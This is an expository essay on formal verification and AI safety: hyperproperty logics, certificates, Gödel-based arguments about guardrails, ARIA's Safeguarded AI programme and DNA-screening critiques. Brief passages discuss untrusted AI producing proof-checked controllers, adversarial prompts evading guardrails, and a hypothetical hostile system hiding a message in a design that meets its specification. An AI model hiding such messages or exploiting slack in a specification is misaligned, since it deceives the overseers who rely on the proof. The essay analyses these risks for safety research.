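Comparisons also arise in specifications about secrecy, fairness and robustness. A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs of a system. In an ordinary probabilistic temporal logic, each probability operator refers to a single random run. *HyperPCTL* (2018) extends PCTL so that one formula can refer to several starting states. Such a formula can state the first reading, "the probability of death from the treated state is no higher than from the untreated state". *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) presents a logic whose formulas can name several random runs, and proves that it can express strictly more than its single-run counterpart.

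To capture the second reading, the two runs have to share the patient's noise as well as be named, and that information has to be in the model. If a logic draws the treated and untreated runs independently, the probability that the patient dies in the treated run and lives in the untreated one is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, which is correct for the second treatment but wrong for the first.

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) adds comparisons between policies. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Carelli and Finkbeiner, 2026) adds probabilities that depend on an entire history. Its logic can express the requirement that the probability of a blackout, given that winter's weather, exceeds 40 per cent in at most 10 per cent of winters. A limit on the average probability over all winters could be met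 even if a few winters were very dangerous.

An infinitely long history usually has probability zero, so the standard formula for conditional probability would divide by zero. Carelli and Finkbeiner instead use measure disintegration, an established technique that splits one distribution into a family of conditional distributions. Their new logic is, again, built from existing mathematics.

The extra expressiveness makes checking harder:

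| Logic | What it compares | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| HyperPCTL | Probabilities from several states | An algorithm exists, but the cost grows steeply with the number of states a formula refers to |
| Dimitrova and colleagues | Policies and runs | Undecidable in general, with partial methods for some formulas |
| Carelli and Finkbeiner, full logic | Probabilities given a history | Undecidable |
| Carelli and Finkbeiner, only equalities and comparisons with 1 | Whether extra information changes a probability | Polynomial time |
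| Carelli and Finkbeiner, only comparisons with 0 and 1 | What is almost certain or almost impossible | Decidable, but the cost can be a tower of exponentials |

The polynomial-time fragment is useful for secrecy, where a secret should make no difference to the probability of any output. Neither decidable fragment includes limits such as "at most 5 per cent".

### Scores for neural networks

A neural network is a function like any other, so ARIA's thesis treats it as a practical challenge rather than a gap in what mathematics can describe. Training a network to meet a specification is harder, because a formula is either true or false and doesn't show how close the network came. Quantitative logics replace true and false with a score. If a dosing network should recommend at most 10 milligrams and recommends 12, the score is a violation of 2, which training can then reduce step by step.

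The difficulty is how to score "and". Suppose a network violates one requirement by 2 and another by 1. If "and" takes the larger violation, the score is 2, and training doesn't reduce the smaller one until the larger has shrunk. If "and" adds the violations, the score is 3 and training reduces both, but stating a requirement twice doubles its score, so "A and A" no longer means the same as "A". Designers therefore have to decide which familiar law of logic to give up.

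Even if the score is zero on all the training examples, another input may violate the requirement, so a proof still requires a verifier like those for the ACAS Xu networks.

Capucci and Myers's theory of Lyapunov functions also replaces yes-or-no conditions with numbers, but for whole systems. It treats the randomness in separate systems as independent, so to compare treated and untreated copies of a patient, a modeller would have to connect both copies to the same source of noise.

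### Questions that no algorithm settles in general

Some questions are undecidable even with a simple specification. The thermostat's clock and stopwatch were an example for hybrid systems, and the same problem arises for decisions with partial information. A doctor sees symptoms but not the infection, so the best treatment can depend on everything she has observed. Her probability that the patient is infected can take infinitely many values over time. Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every such model whether some policy cures the patient with a probability above a given level. Checking one policy with finite memory is much easier because the policy and the patient together form a Markov chain, a model with known probabilities and no choices, so PCTL's linear equations apply.

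Some questions are hard to answer even for Markov chains. Suppose patients on a ward move among a few states each hour with known probabilities, and the specification is that at every hour, the probability of being in the critical state is below 10 per cent. The probability that a patient ever becomes critical can be found by solving linear equations, but checking this specification requires proving that a sequence of probabilities, each a fixed linear combination of earlier ones, never reaches 10 per cent. An algorithm that could always settle this would also solve the Skolem problem, which is to determine whether a sequence defined by such a recurrence ever reaches zero. Mathematicians have tried for decades to find an algorithm for the Skolem problem or prove that none exists, but have succeeded only for short recurrences, such as those in which each term depends on at most four earlier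 ones.

In practice, most wards would cause no trouble. If the probability settles at 6 per cent, one can calculate an hour after which it stays below 10 per cent and check the earlier hours one by one. The difficulty arises when the probability keeps coming close to 10 per cent.

### Gödel's theorems for and against verification

Omohundro argued that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of every safety property a system has. If this were right, undecidability would matter less, because someone would only have to find the proof.

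The completeness theorem guarantees that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in *every* structure that satisfies them. It does not guarantee a proof of a safety property that is true of the actual system but false in some other structure that satisfies the same axioms.

For example, a controller could go through all the proofs in standard set theory, one by one, and open a valve if it finds a contradiction. If set theory is consistent, the valve never opens and the system is safe. But a proof within set theory that the valve never opens would also prove that set theory is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

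A shorter argument also shows that no fixed, reliable system of axioms can prove the safety of every safe program. If one could, we could run any program while searching for a proof that it is safe. Either the program would eventually do something unsafe, or the search would eventually find a proof. We could therefore determine, for every program, whether it ever does something unsafe, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed to be impossible.

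But no engineer would build that valve controller. People who design a safe system usually have a reason to expect it to be safe, and they can often turn that reason into a proof. Omohundro's advice to design systems so that they can be verified makes sense even without the completeness theorem.

Others use the limits of logic to argue that verification must fail. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. The theorem rules out a verifier that gives the right answer about all programs, but still allows proofs about particular ones, such as those for the thermostat. A verifier can also answer "not proved" and reject a system that may be safe.

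The paper adds that finite hardware does not help because, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide which logical statements are true in all finite structures, whatever their size. A particular computer has a fixed size, so in principle one could check all its states, but their enormous number makes this impractical.

In June 2026, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The author is Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the institute. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a preprint of the work, considers a checker that accepts a statement only with a valid proof. The argument has three steps:

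- Take a number n and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that the policy forbids. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many programs of length n or less, so the statement is true for some x.
- Suppose the checker could verify such a statement. A program could then search through prompts and proofs until it found one, and output that x.
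- The search program only has to store the number n and some fixed instructions, so for large n it is shorter than n. But then a program shorter than n outputs x, which contradicts the verified statement.

This is Gregory Chaitin's form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. It shows that the checker cannot prove some true statements about how long a program must be to output a given prompt. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow, because the unprovable statement is not about whether x is harmful or whether a guardrail lets it through.

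A guardrail that blocks everything except 1,000 approved questions is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to its checker but no forbidden prompt gets through. Such a guardrail would also block many harmless prompts, which Vassilev's definition of alignment requires the system to accept, but the theorem doesn't address that requirement either. If the search program is taken literally, it needs a way to list all forbidden prompts up to a given length, and anyone who had that could use it as a perfect filter.

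Vassilev has a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. According to this theorem, there is a true statement that the checker can't verify. But Vassilev counts the case in which the statement is false for every forbidden prompt as confirmation, although a false statement is not an unverifiable truth.

Vassilev recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. This is sensible, but the record of successful attacks on real systems supports it better than the theorem does.

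### Certificates

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system. It leaves room for a proof about one system, if someone can find it. Suppose a risk level starts at 0 and changes by one at each step, up with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3. Harm occurs if it ever reaches 10. The level can fall without limit, so nobody can check the states one by one. But consider the function

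V(x) = 2^(x−10)

One step up doubles V and one step down halves it, so its expected value after a step is

1/3 × 2V + 2/3 × V/2 = V

V is never negative, and on average it does not grow. Ville's inequality, which also limited how implausible a true theory could become, therefore implies that the probability of V ever reaching 1 is at most V's starting value. V starts at 1/1,024, at level 0, and is 1 at level 10, so the probability of harm is at most 1/1,024, however long the process runs.

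A supermartingale is a function whose expected value never increases from one step to the next. It is the random-system counterpart of a Lyapunov function.

The bound also holds if p, the probability of a step up, is unknown and changes at every step, as long as it never exceeds 1/3. The expected value of V after a step is (0.5 + 1.5p) × V, which is at most V for any such p. At a constant p of 0.35, this certificate fails, but another function of the same kind gives a bound of about 1 in 490.

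For complicated systems, people train neural networks to serve as certificates. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) trains networks on random runs of hardware designs, then uses a solver to check whether each network is a valid certificate for the whole design. The method outperformed leading academic and commercial tools on a set of standard designs. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a similar approach for random systems and their controllers. A badly trained network fails the check, so training errors waste time but do not produce false guarantees.

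Certificates can also support comparisons with doing nothing. Suppose that in the example, p is 1/3 if the AI system does nothing and 1/4 if it acts. We can put both versions in one model and use the same random number between 0 and 1 to move both levels at each step. If the number is below 1/4, both levels go up. If it is between 1/4 and 1/3, only the do-nothing level goes up, and the other goes down. Otherwise both go down. The level when the AI system acts is then never higher than the level when it does nothing, and anyone can check this invariant.

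This proves the first reading, that harm is no more likely with the AI system than without it. The shared random number can be fictional here, because each version on its own still has the right probabilities. The invariant also proves the second reading, that the AI system never causes harm that doing nothing would have avoided, but only if chance really affects both versions through a shared random number. Without that assumption, the supermartingale V(x) = 3^(x−10) for the AI system alone limits the probability of such harm to 1 in 59,049.

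## The Safeguarded AI programme: one language for many kinds of model

Each case so far has needed its own mathematics. The aircraft proofs used hybrid programs, the chemical plant needed sets of probability distributions, and the comparison with doing nothing needed a causal model. A system that combines features of these cases needs a model that fits the different kinds of mathematics together. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the fullest attempt yet to work out what a language for such models must do.

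In the original plan, people and AI systems would write a world model and a specification in this language. An untrusted AI system would then produce a controller with a proof certificate, and a trusted checker would accept or reject it. ARIA began with the theory because, as it wrote in its 2024 call for proposals, most of the programme depended on whether the theorists made progress.

### What the language has to do

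Suppose a neural network schedules deliveries of liquid oxygen to hospitals, and the specification is that hospitals almost never run out.

The oxygen level in a hospital's tank falls continuously, so a differential equation describes it. Trucks queue at a depot and compete for filling points, so a Petri net suits them. Patients arrive at random, and the scheduler is a neural network. No single field's usual models cover all of this. The call lists about twenty kinds of model that the language might have to represent, including several kinds of game between decision-makers. It also asks for a way to store a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, since verifiers like those for ACAS Xu have to work through a network's individual units.

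The language should combine probability with nondeterminism, because records may give the odds that a truck breaks down but not the odds that a supplier goes on strike. It should also let models leave some results undefined (partiality), for example when a formula for tank pressure holds only below a certain temperature.

ARIA asks for three ways of joining models, because the parts of a real system affect each other in different ways:

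- A system can switch between modes, such as normal deliveries and rationing.
- Two models can run side by side and agree on what they share, as the models of the depot and the roads must agree on which trucks are at the gate.
- One model's output can set another's parameters, as when a weather model sets the driving times.

A model that follows every truck is too detailed for most proofs, so an engineer might prefer one that uses daily totals. A proof about the simple model is useful only if someone has also proved how the two models correspond. The simple model may match the detailed one exactly, be a sound over-approximation of it, or differ from it by no more than a fixed amount. If the tank never falls below 10 per cent in the simple model, and the two models always agree to within 3 percentage points, it never falls below 7 per cent in the detailed one. If they agree only to within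 12 points, the proof does not rule out an empty tank.

The specification might be that, for every starting level above 40 per cent, either the probability that the tank runs dry within a week is at most 0.001, or the probability that an alarm goes off by the third day is at least 0.99. ARIA wants the language to support certificates for claims like this, which combine probabilities at different times. It also wants the checker to accept several kinds of certificate, because the best kind depends on the claim. A log from an automatic solver might serve as the certificate for a claim about the depot's software, while a supermartingale would suit a claim about the random demand.

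Finally, version control is meant to handle changes in the hospitals. If one of them opens a new ward, engineers should be able to update its model and recheck only the parts of the proof that the change affects.

ARIA gives priority to combining kinds of uncertainty, joining models and supporting version control, which it says the language "should" do. It says the language "could" support most of the individual certificates and relations between models. Mathematicians already have theories for nearly every item on the list, but ARIA complains that these theories belong to separate research communities that do not know each other's concepts.

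### The comparison with Codd's databases

ARIA has twice compared its most ambitious goal to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970. The model organizes all data into tables. After the Iberian blackout, for example, one table might list each generator and its province, and another each generator and the voltage at which it disconnects. An investigator could then ask for all generators in Granada that disconnect below 435 kilovolts.

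Programmers using earlier databases had to write instructions for following links from record to record, and a change in the storage layout could break their programs. With Codd's model, users describe the data they want and the software determines how to find it. SQL, the standard language for writing these descriptions, developed from this idea.

ARIA hopes to do the same for uncertain knowledge. Someone could ask for a bound on the probability of a blackout without knowing how each team built its part of the model. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA adds that the heaviest users would now be AI agents rather than people.

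The comparison also gives a reason for caution, because the relational model succeeded partly by being less expressive than a programming language, whereas ARIA's list mostly describes ways to express more. A query built from Codd's basic operations can find everything within two links of a substation, or within any fixed number of links, but not everything connected to it through a chain of any length. In return for this limit, every query finishes, and the software can rearrange it to run faster. The SQL standard added recursive queries, which can follow such chains, only in 1999.

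### State spaces that are σ-compact

Many verification tools assume that a system has finitely many states, that its states are discrete, or that a finite list of numbers describes each state. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA aims to drop all three assumptions and require only that the state space be σ-compact.

A set is compact if every collection of open sets that covers it contains finitely many sets that also cover it. The range of possible levels in a tank, from 0 to 100 per cent, is compact. Compact sets make verification easier because, for any tolerance, one can pick finitely many sample states so that every state is within that tolerance of a sample. A space is σ-compact if it is the union of countably many compact sets.

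The real line is not compact, but it is σ-compact, because it is the union of the compact intervals [−1, 1], [−2, 2], and so on. States can also consist of infinitely many numbers. If a controller keeps an endless log of tank levels, each between 0 and 100, the set of all possible logs is compact.

But if each entry in the log can be any real number, the set of logs is not σ-compact:

- Suppose it were the union of compact sets K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on.
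- Among the logs in K₁, the first entry has a maximum, because K₁ is compact. Among those in K₂, the second entry has a maximum, and so on.
- Take a log whose first entry exceeds the first maximum, whose second entry exceeds the second, and so on.
- This log is in none of the sets, which is a contradiction.

The same difficulty arises in engineering models. The temperature along a pipe is a function, and a partial differential equation describes how it changes. The set of all continuous temperature profiles is not σ-compact if the distance between two profiles is their largest difference at any point. But the profiles with some finite limit on their steepness form a σ-compact space, because it is the union of the profiles whose temperature and slope never exceed 1 in size, those for which they never exceed 2, and so on, and each of these sets is compact. A modeller can therefore use functions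 as states, but has to justify excluding profiles with unlimited steepness.

ARIA does not explain why it chose this condition, but it probably makes probability distributions easier to handle. For every probability distribution on the real line, some interval from −n to n contains all but at most a millionth of the probability. The same is true in every σ-compact space, with a compact set in place of the interval. A verifier could examine the compact set and add one millionth to its upper bound on the probability of harm to cover everything outside it.

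### From many teams to a few

The 2024 call offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory, with 10 to 16 awards expected. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 18 theory projects in September 2026. At least seven of them were closed, including those on quasi-Borel spaces and infra-Bayesianism. The projects of Myers, Capucci and Staton were among those still active.

In November 2025, Baez reported on his blog, Azimuth, that Dalrymple had split off all but a few theory teams from the main project and let them work on whatever they liked. The main project still had three parts: software for programming with category theory, the double operadic theory of systems, and example applications. Baez was outside the programme and apologised in advance for any errors.

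From the start, ARIA had planned to narrow the work. The 2024 call set aside only £1.9 million for the second phase of theory, in which a lead author would produce a single definition of the language. The double operadic theory was also an early favourite. *Category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025), a February talk by one of the funded researchers, had already placed it at the centre of the approach.

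ARIA had intended to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems that would help people write models, search for proofs and train controllers that could be certified. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for the team to the toolkit.

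The applications changed too. The original plan concentrated on digitally controlled physical systems, such as power grids. In the interview, Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for the internet connections that such systems use, and the 2026 thesis makes cybersecurity the initial focus. It cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

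Dalrymple announced his departure in April 2026. His successor, Nora Ammann (2026), published the revised thesis on 20 May. In August, ARIA moved the programme into a portfolio called Trust Everything, Everywhere. A notice now accompanying Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* says the move did not affect any active funding. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### The theory document

The theorists' main result is supposed to be a document of about 300 pages, due in September 2026, that defines the language and its mathematics. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from mid-2026, Dalrymple said the work was going well. On 24 September, however, ARIA's website still described the document as an intended output, and no public version seems to have appeared since, so nobody outside the programme can yet judge what it proves.

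The published papers suggest some of what the language will contain, such as the double operadic theory and Capucci and Myers's rules for combining Lyapunov functions. Myers also co-wrote *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which gives a new account of how systems relate to their interfaces and wirings. It leaves the earlier results intact but shows that the theorists were still reworking the foundations in July. These papers do not yet define a language that covers ARIA's list.

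### Kolm and Geolog

The programme's software is also at an early stage. Dalrymple described Kolm, which is partly a proof assistant but mainly a database. He expects AI progress to come from huge numbers of agents working in parallel. Kolm would let these agents build very large proofs together, checking each addition as it arrives. The developers plan to add Kolm to Lean as a command that completes proof steps, and to let Kolm import theorems that Lean has checked.

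ARIA's 2026 thesis compares a proof database to an ordinary database, which rejects entries that break its rules, such as an order from a customer who does not exist. In a proof database, the rules include those of logic, and the database can require a valid proof with each theorem. Every stored theorem is then true, provided that the checker and its axioms are sound.

Geolog, a database language from the same programme, shows how this could work, although it is unclear how it relates to Kolm. Ink & Switch's *collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding ai* names Geolog as one of the lab's three main goals in the programme. Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* (2026) describes a prototype and gives an example that one can read as a small factory, where machining turns a raw part into a machined part, and assembly uses up one raw part and one machined part to make a product.

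To record that two raw parts can become a product, the database stores the steps rather than just "yes". One part is machined, then assembled with the other. The database also stores which part goes into which step. Geolog's rules check that every step receives all its inputs and that every part is either supplied at the start or produced by a step. If someone deletes the record of the second raw part, the assembly step lacks an input and the check fails.

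A safety guarantee usually requires a proof that no sequence of steps leads to a bad state. For example, the factory can never make a product from a single raw part, because assembly needs two parts and machining does not change the number of parts. To store this argument, a database must be able to record formulas and steps of reasoning.

The developers disagreed about how to do this, according to Obsidian Systems' *Geolog storage engine meeting* (2026). Dalrymple wanted to store formulas and proofs as ordinary data, so that Geolog could accommodate any logic. A colleague, Owen, preferred to extend Geolog's own logic, for instance in how it handles real numbers. According to the notes, Dalrymple's approach would make checking slower, because Geolog can check its own simple rules quickly but loses much of this speed when it works through an encoding. The same issue arose with Lean, which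 can encode everything, though not every encoding is practical.

The prototype allows only finite models, which is far short of the aim of supporting σ-compact spaces. A finite proof can describe an infinite space, as proofs about the real numbers do, but someone still has to build support for such spaces. The prototype's documentation attributes essentially the whole project to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5. If such a program became the trusted checker, a mistake in it could undermine every proof, so people would have to examine at least the part that accepts proofs.

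Version control is difficult because merging two consistent models can produce an inconsistent one. After a blackout, some power stations need electricity from another station to restart. Suppose one engineer records that station A needs power from station B, while another, working on a separate copy, records that B needs power from A. Software that merges text would accept both lines, but in the combined model neither station can start. ARIA wants the merge to report which rule the combined model breaks. The software could then keep as much of both copies as possible, but here it could drop either line, so a person has to find out which engineer was right.

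### Slow theory or better AI?

One explanation for the programme's change of direction is that the theory would not be ready in time. Dalrymple predicted in 2022 that the approach would take five to ten years. He now thinks it would have to be ready already to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligence. The approach also required everyone with enough computing power to adopt it or something equivalent. He no longer expects them to agree to this, partly because China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chip-making equipment. The 2026 thesis likewise describes a timely international consensus as less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient.

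Another explanation is that AI-written proofs made tools the better investment. Dalrymple thought ARIA probably would not have found a suitable team through the cancelled competition. If general-purpose models were going to learn to write proofs anyway, ARIA could contribute more by building the language and the checker. AI companies might also use these tools to train their models, because a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests.

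The second explanation fits the funding decisions better, though the first fits the change of aims. ARIA took the £18 million from machine learning, not theory, and the reduction in theory teams largely followed the 2024 plan. The theorists also seem close to their original schedule. But a theory that is ready in late 2026, with usable tools at the end of 2027, comes too late for the international arrangement it was supposed to support.

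Neither explanation implies that the mathematics failed, but after the turn to cybersecurity, existing mathematics is probably sufficient for ARIA's most immediate goal. Software has discrete states and exact rules, and researchers verified the operating-system kernel seL4, one of the components in HACMS, in 2009. Checking a firewall's code does not require credal sets or a new theory of how to join differential equations. The programme may therefore end before anyone has tested the richer theory on a power grid.

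### What AI-written proofs leave to people

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification a normal part of software engineering. In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, he argues that fully automatic proofs would make verification far cheaper, and that people could then use AI-written code without reviewing it by hand. Language models often produce convincing but invalid proofs, but a proof checker rejects them.

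Easier methods of proof might have saved most of the hundreds of hours people spent guiding the ACAS X proof, but they would not have shown how quickly pilots respond to an advisory. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification and the assumptions. ARIA's 2026 thesis includes work on helping people inspect both.

This also changes the case for a more expressive language. If an AI system can find a proof as easily in a clumsy encoding as in an elegant one, short descriptions matter less for proofs than for specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read.

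Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple for The Cognitive Revolution, worried that a world model just moves the uncertainty from the AI system to the model. Dalrymple replied that scientific laws are short and that physicists have tested them far beyond the conditions that matter for infrastructure. A proof about a power grid could be too complicated for anyone to follow but rest on assumptions that thousands of scientists could check together.

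This answer is good for the laws of physics but less convincing for the other facts a model needs, such as the settings of each generator's protective relays. You can't derive these settings from a short law, and in Spain many of them were wrong.

Specifications also have to account for how an AI system might exploit the choices they leave open. Suppose a superintelligent system designs a protective mask and proves that it meets limits on cost, weight and filtration. Many designs would meet these limits, and a hostile system could choose one with a hidden message in its surface. Dalrymple proposes adding tie-breaking criteria, perhaps 50 of them, until only one design is best. He guesses that tasks with such unique answers make up 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. The extra criteria make the proof harder, because the system has to show that no other possible design is as good, not just that its own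 meets the limits.

### Is a single language necessary?

The main argument for a common language is that it saves work. Twenty kinds of model form 190 pairs, and without a common language, each pair would need its own rule for joining them. A common language replaces those rules with twenty translations, one for each kind of model. This helps only if the translations preserve the properties that people want to prove.

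Most applications do not need twenty kinds of model. Ink & Switch report that the programme is investing in stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, which combine several kinds in one. A token can carry data, such as a truck's position and load. The data can change continuously while the token stays in one place in the net, and random events can move the token to another. In a notebook for the programme, Ink & Switch use these nets to model an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. The nets would suit most of the oxygen example, but their standard form gives every uncertain event a probability, so the modeller would need another way to represent the strike.

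The 2026 thesis describes ARIA's current aim as a common foundation in which people can define and combine languages for particular applications, which is not quite a single language. The programme already has several such languages, including these Petri nets, Geolog and alifib, which Ink & Switch's notebook describes as a proof assistant whose programs are diagrams.

A more modest alternative would be to share guarantees instead of models, as in assume-guarantee reasoning. Grid engineers could keep their own software, and generator manufacturers could keep their equations secret, as long as both published their assumptions and guarantees. Both sides would need the same definitions of voltage, reactive power and time to combine these, but they could use different mathematics for everything else.

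This works well for claims that always hold. Claims about probability are harder to combine because the parts may fail from a shared cause, as the chemical plant's protective layers may. To get useful bounds, the teams have to state what their models have in common, such as the weather. A common language for interfaces and shared causes would be enough for this, and could be much smaller than one that represents everything on ARIA's list.

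## Screening DNA orders: is mathematics what is missing?

A DNA synthesis machine makes strands of DNA from a sequence entered into a computer. Biologists use this DNA to develop vaccines and study diseases, but a few sequences could help someone start an epidemic. One proposal is to build machines that accept an order only with a proof that it is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough for proofs like this. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk later that year, Tegmark set the very high standard that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a proof that the risk of a harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

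Critics of this proposal mostly think that the missing thing is biology. If they are right, a more expressive framework would not help much.

### Rules, measurements and computing power

A detailed 2024 critique by Andrew Dickson uses the Mars rover Perseverance as an example. Engineers verified that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. By that estimate, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 per cent.

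A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would have to cover the physical part that the rover's engineers left out. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. He gives three reasons why nobody can do this:

- Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which a proof could start.
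- Nobody can measure the starting state of a body in enough detail. Google scientists spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the data take up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes.
- Nobody has enough computing power. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work, even if human cells were equally simple and did not affect each other.

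The argument about measurement is the weakest, because a proof can start from ranges instead of exact values. Omohundro mentions a weight on a spring as an example. Without friction, its energy never changes, so in suitable units x² + v² is constant, where x is the weight's displacement and v its velocity. Suppose we know only that x starts between −3 and 3 and v between −4 and 4. Then x² + v² is at most 25, so the weight never moves more than 5 units from its resting point.

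This proof also avoids the problem of computing power, because it doesn't simulate anything. Lyapunov functions and supermartingales work in a similar way. But someone has to find a suitable quantity for each system, and nobody knows of one that separates harmless viruses from harmful ones. Richer mathematics might make such a quantity easier to write down, but biologists would first need some idea of what it is.

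The argument about missing rules is the strongest. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool and generally likes formal verification, makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he thinks a proof of safety would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

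A credal set can represent this ignorance but cannot reduce it. If nobody knows whether a sequence is harmful, the upper probability of harm is close to 1, and the verifier rejects the order. Rejecting it may be right, but people can make that decision without a new theory of uncertainty.

### Faults that nobody knows about

In the online discussion of Dickson's critique, one commenter compared the problem to a software bug. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that her program never sends a series of ordinary messages that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere. She can state this in existing logic:

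for every server s, and every series of messages m that the program can send to s, s does not fail on m

The commenter thinks a programmer can prove a lot about her own code, for example that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But "every server" includes machines whose code she has never seen, and she would need facts about all of them to prove the statement.

For software, these facts are at least written down. If the programmer obtained a server's code, she could look for the bug. Nobody has anything comparable for the human body, so nobody knows the premises needed to prove that "no human cell reacts harmfully to this sequence". The difficulty is not expressiveness, since this statement is as short as the one about servers.

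The programmer could make up for what she doesn't know by assuming that a server may fail on any series of messages it has not already handled safely. This over-approximation is sound, but it would let her program send only series that the server has already handled safely. For DNA, the same assumption would allow only sequences that people already have reason to think are safe.

### Why water freezes when it does

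Omohundro disagrees with Dickson about the missing rules, at least for physics. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Physicists have confirmed these theories up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts.

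A critic replied that nobody can know this, because nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for everyday phenomena such as turbulence. The discussion then turned to the freezing of water. A supporter of Omohundro's view explained how one would calculate the freezing point:

- Ignore gravity between molecules and the weak nuclear force, because their effect on water is negligible.
- Calculate how quarks form protons and neutrons, and how these form nuclei. Supercomputers can predict the mass of a proton fairly well. But an oxygen nucleus contains 16 protons and neutrons, and direct calculations manage only about two, so physicists switch to an approximate theory.
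- Calculate how nuclei and electrons interact. The theory for this is extremely accurate. Two very different ways of measuring its main constant agree to one part in 100 million.
- Simulate a large number of molecules, with further approximations, and find the temperature at which they freeze.

The supporter concluded that with unlimited computing power and no approximations, the known laws would give the freezing point that we observe.

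The critic objected that nobody has ever connected all these levels. Physicists make different approximations for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, and they often rely on large-scale experiments to find out which ones work. Someone who knew all of quantum field theory but had never seen or experimented with ice could not predict how water freezes under pressure into unusual crystals such as ice VII.

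Both may be right, because the supporter was describing what the laws determine and the critic was describing what people can derive from them. The supporter said that he probably agreed with the critic about formal verification. Complete laws are not enough for a guarantee, which requires an actual derivation or a shortcut with a known error.

One of the supporter's own examples shows how hard it is to know the error of a shortcut. For decades, physicists used a method called density functional theory to calculate band gaps, the energies that electrons need to carry current in a semiconductor. The results were always too low. If a device were safe whenever its band gap exceeded some threshold, an underestimate would err on the side of safety. But physicists know about this bias largely from comparing calculations with experiments, so for a new material they can reasonably expect the result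 to be too low, but they have no proof that it is.

For water, none of this matters much in practice, because anyone can measure the freezing point and use it as an assumption in a proof. But nobody has measured the effects of a new DNA sequence, and the experiment that would reveal them may be the one screening is meant to prevent.

### Moving between levels of description

Coarse-graining a model means replacing its detailed states with summaries. For example, temperature and pressure summarise the motion of about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules in a litre of water. The simplified models in the previous cases, such as the one that uses daily totals instead of individual trucks, are also coarse-grained.

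Let S(z) be the summary of a detailed state z. Let F be the rule that takes the detailed model one step forward, and f the corresponding rule for the coarse model. The coarse model has an error of at most ε per step if, for every detailed state z,

| S(F(z)) − f(S(z)) | ≤ ε

Taking the step and then summarising gives a result within ε of summarising and then taking the step.

Errors accumulate over several steps. Suppose the coarse model's prediction is already off by e, and the rule f can multiply a difference between two states by at most c. After the next step, the error is at most c·e + ε. If the prediction starts out exact, this gives:

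| c | Largest error after 6 steps | Largest error after 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2ε | about 2ε |
| 1 | 6ε | 12ε |
| 10 | 111,111ε | about 10¹¹ε |

A room that cools towards the outside temperature is like the first row, because differences shrink, so old errors fade. The early stage of an infection is more like the last row, because viruses multiply. In that case, even a very accurate coarse model may give no useful limit after a few steps.

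Existing mathematics can express all of this. A theory of maps between systems, like that of Libkind and Myers, could make it easier to track the errors when a model has many parts and levels. But none of these theories gives the value of ε. We may be able to prove a value if both levels are given as equations, but we have to measure ε if we know the detailed level only in part.

Engineers often manage without a proved limit on a model's error. Nora Ammann, who now leads the Safeguarded AI programme, gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, which the developers represented with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, although nobody has certified a limit on the error.

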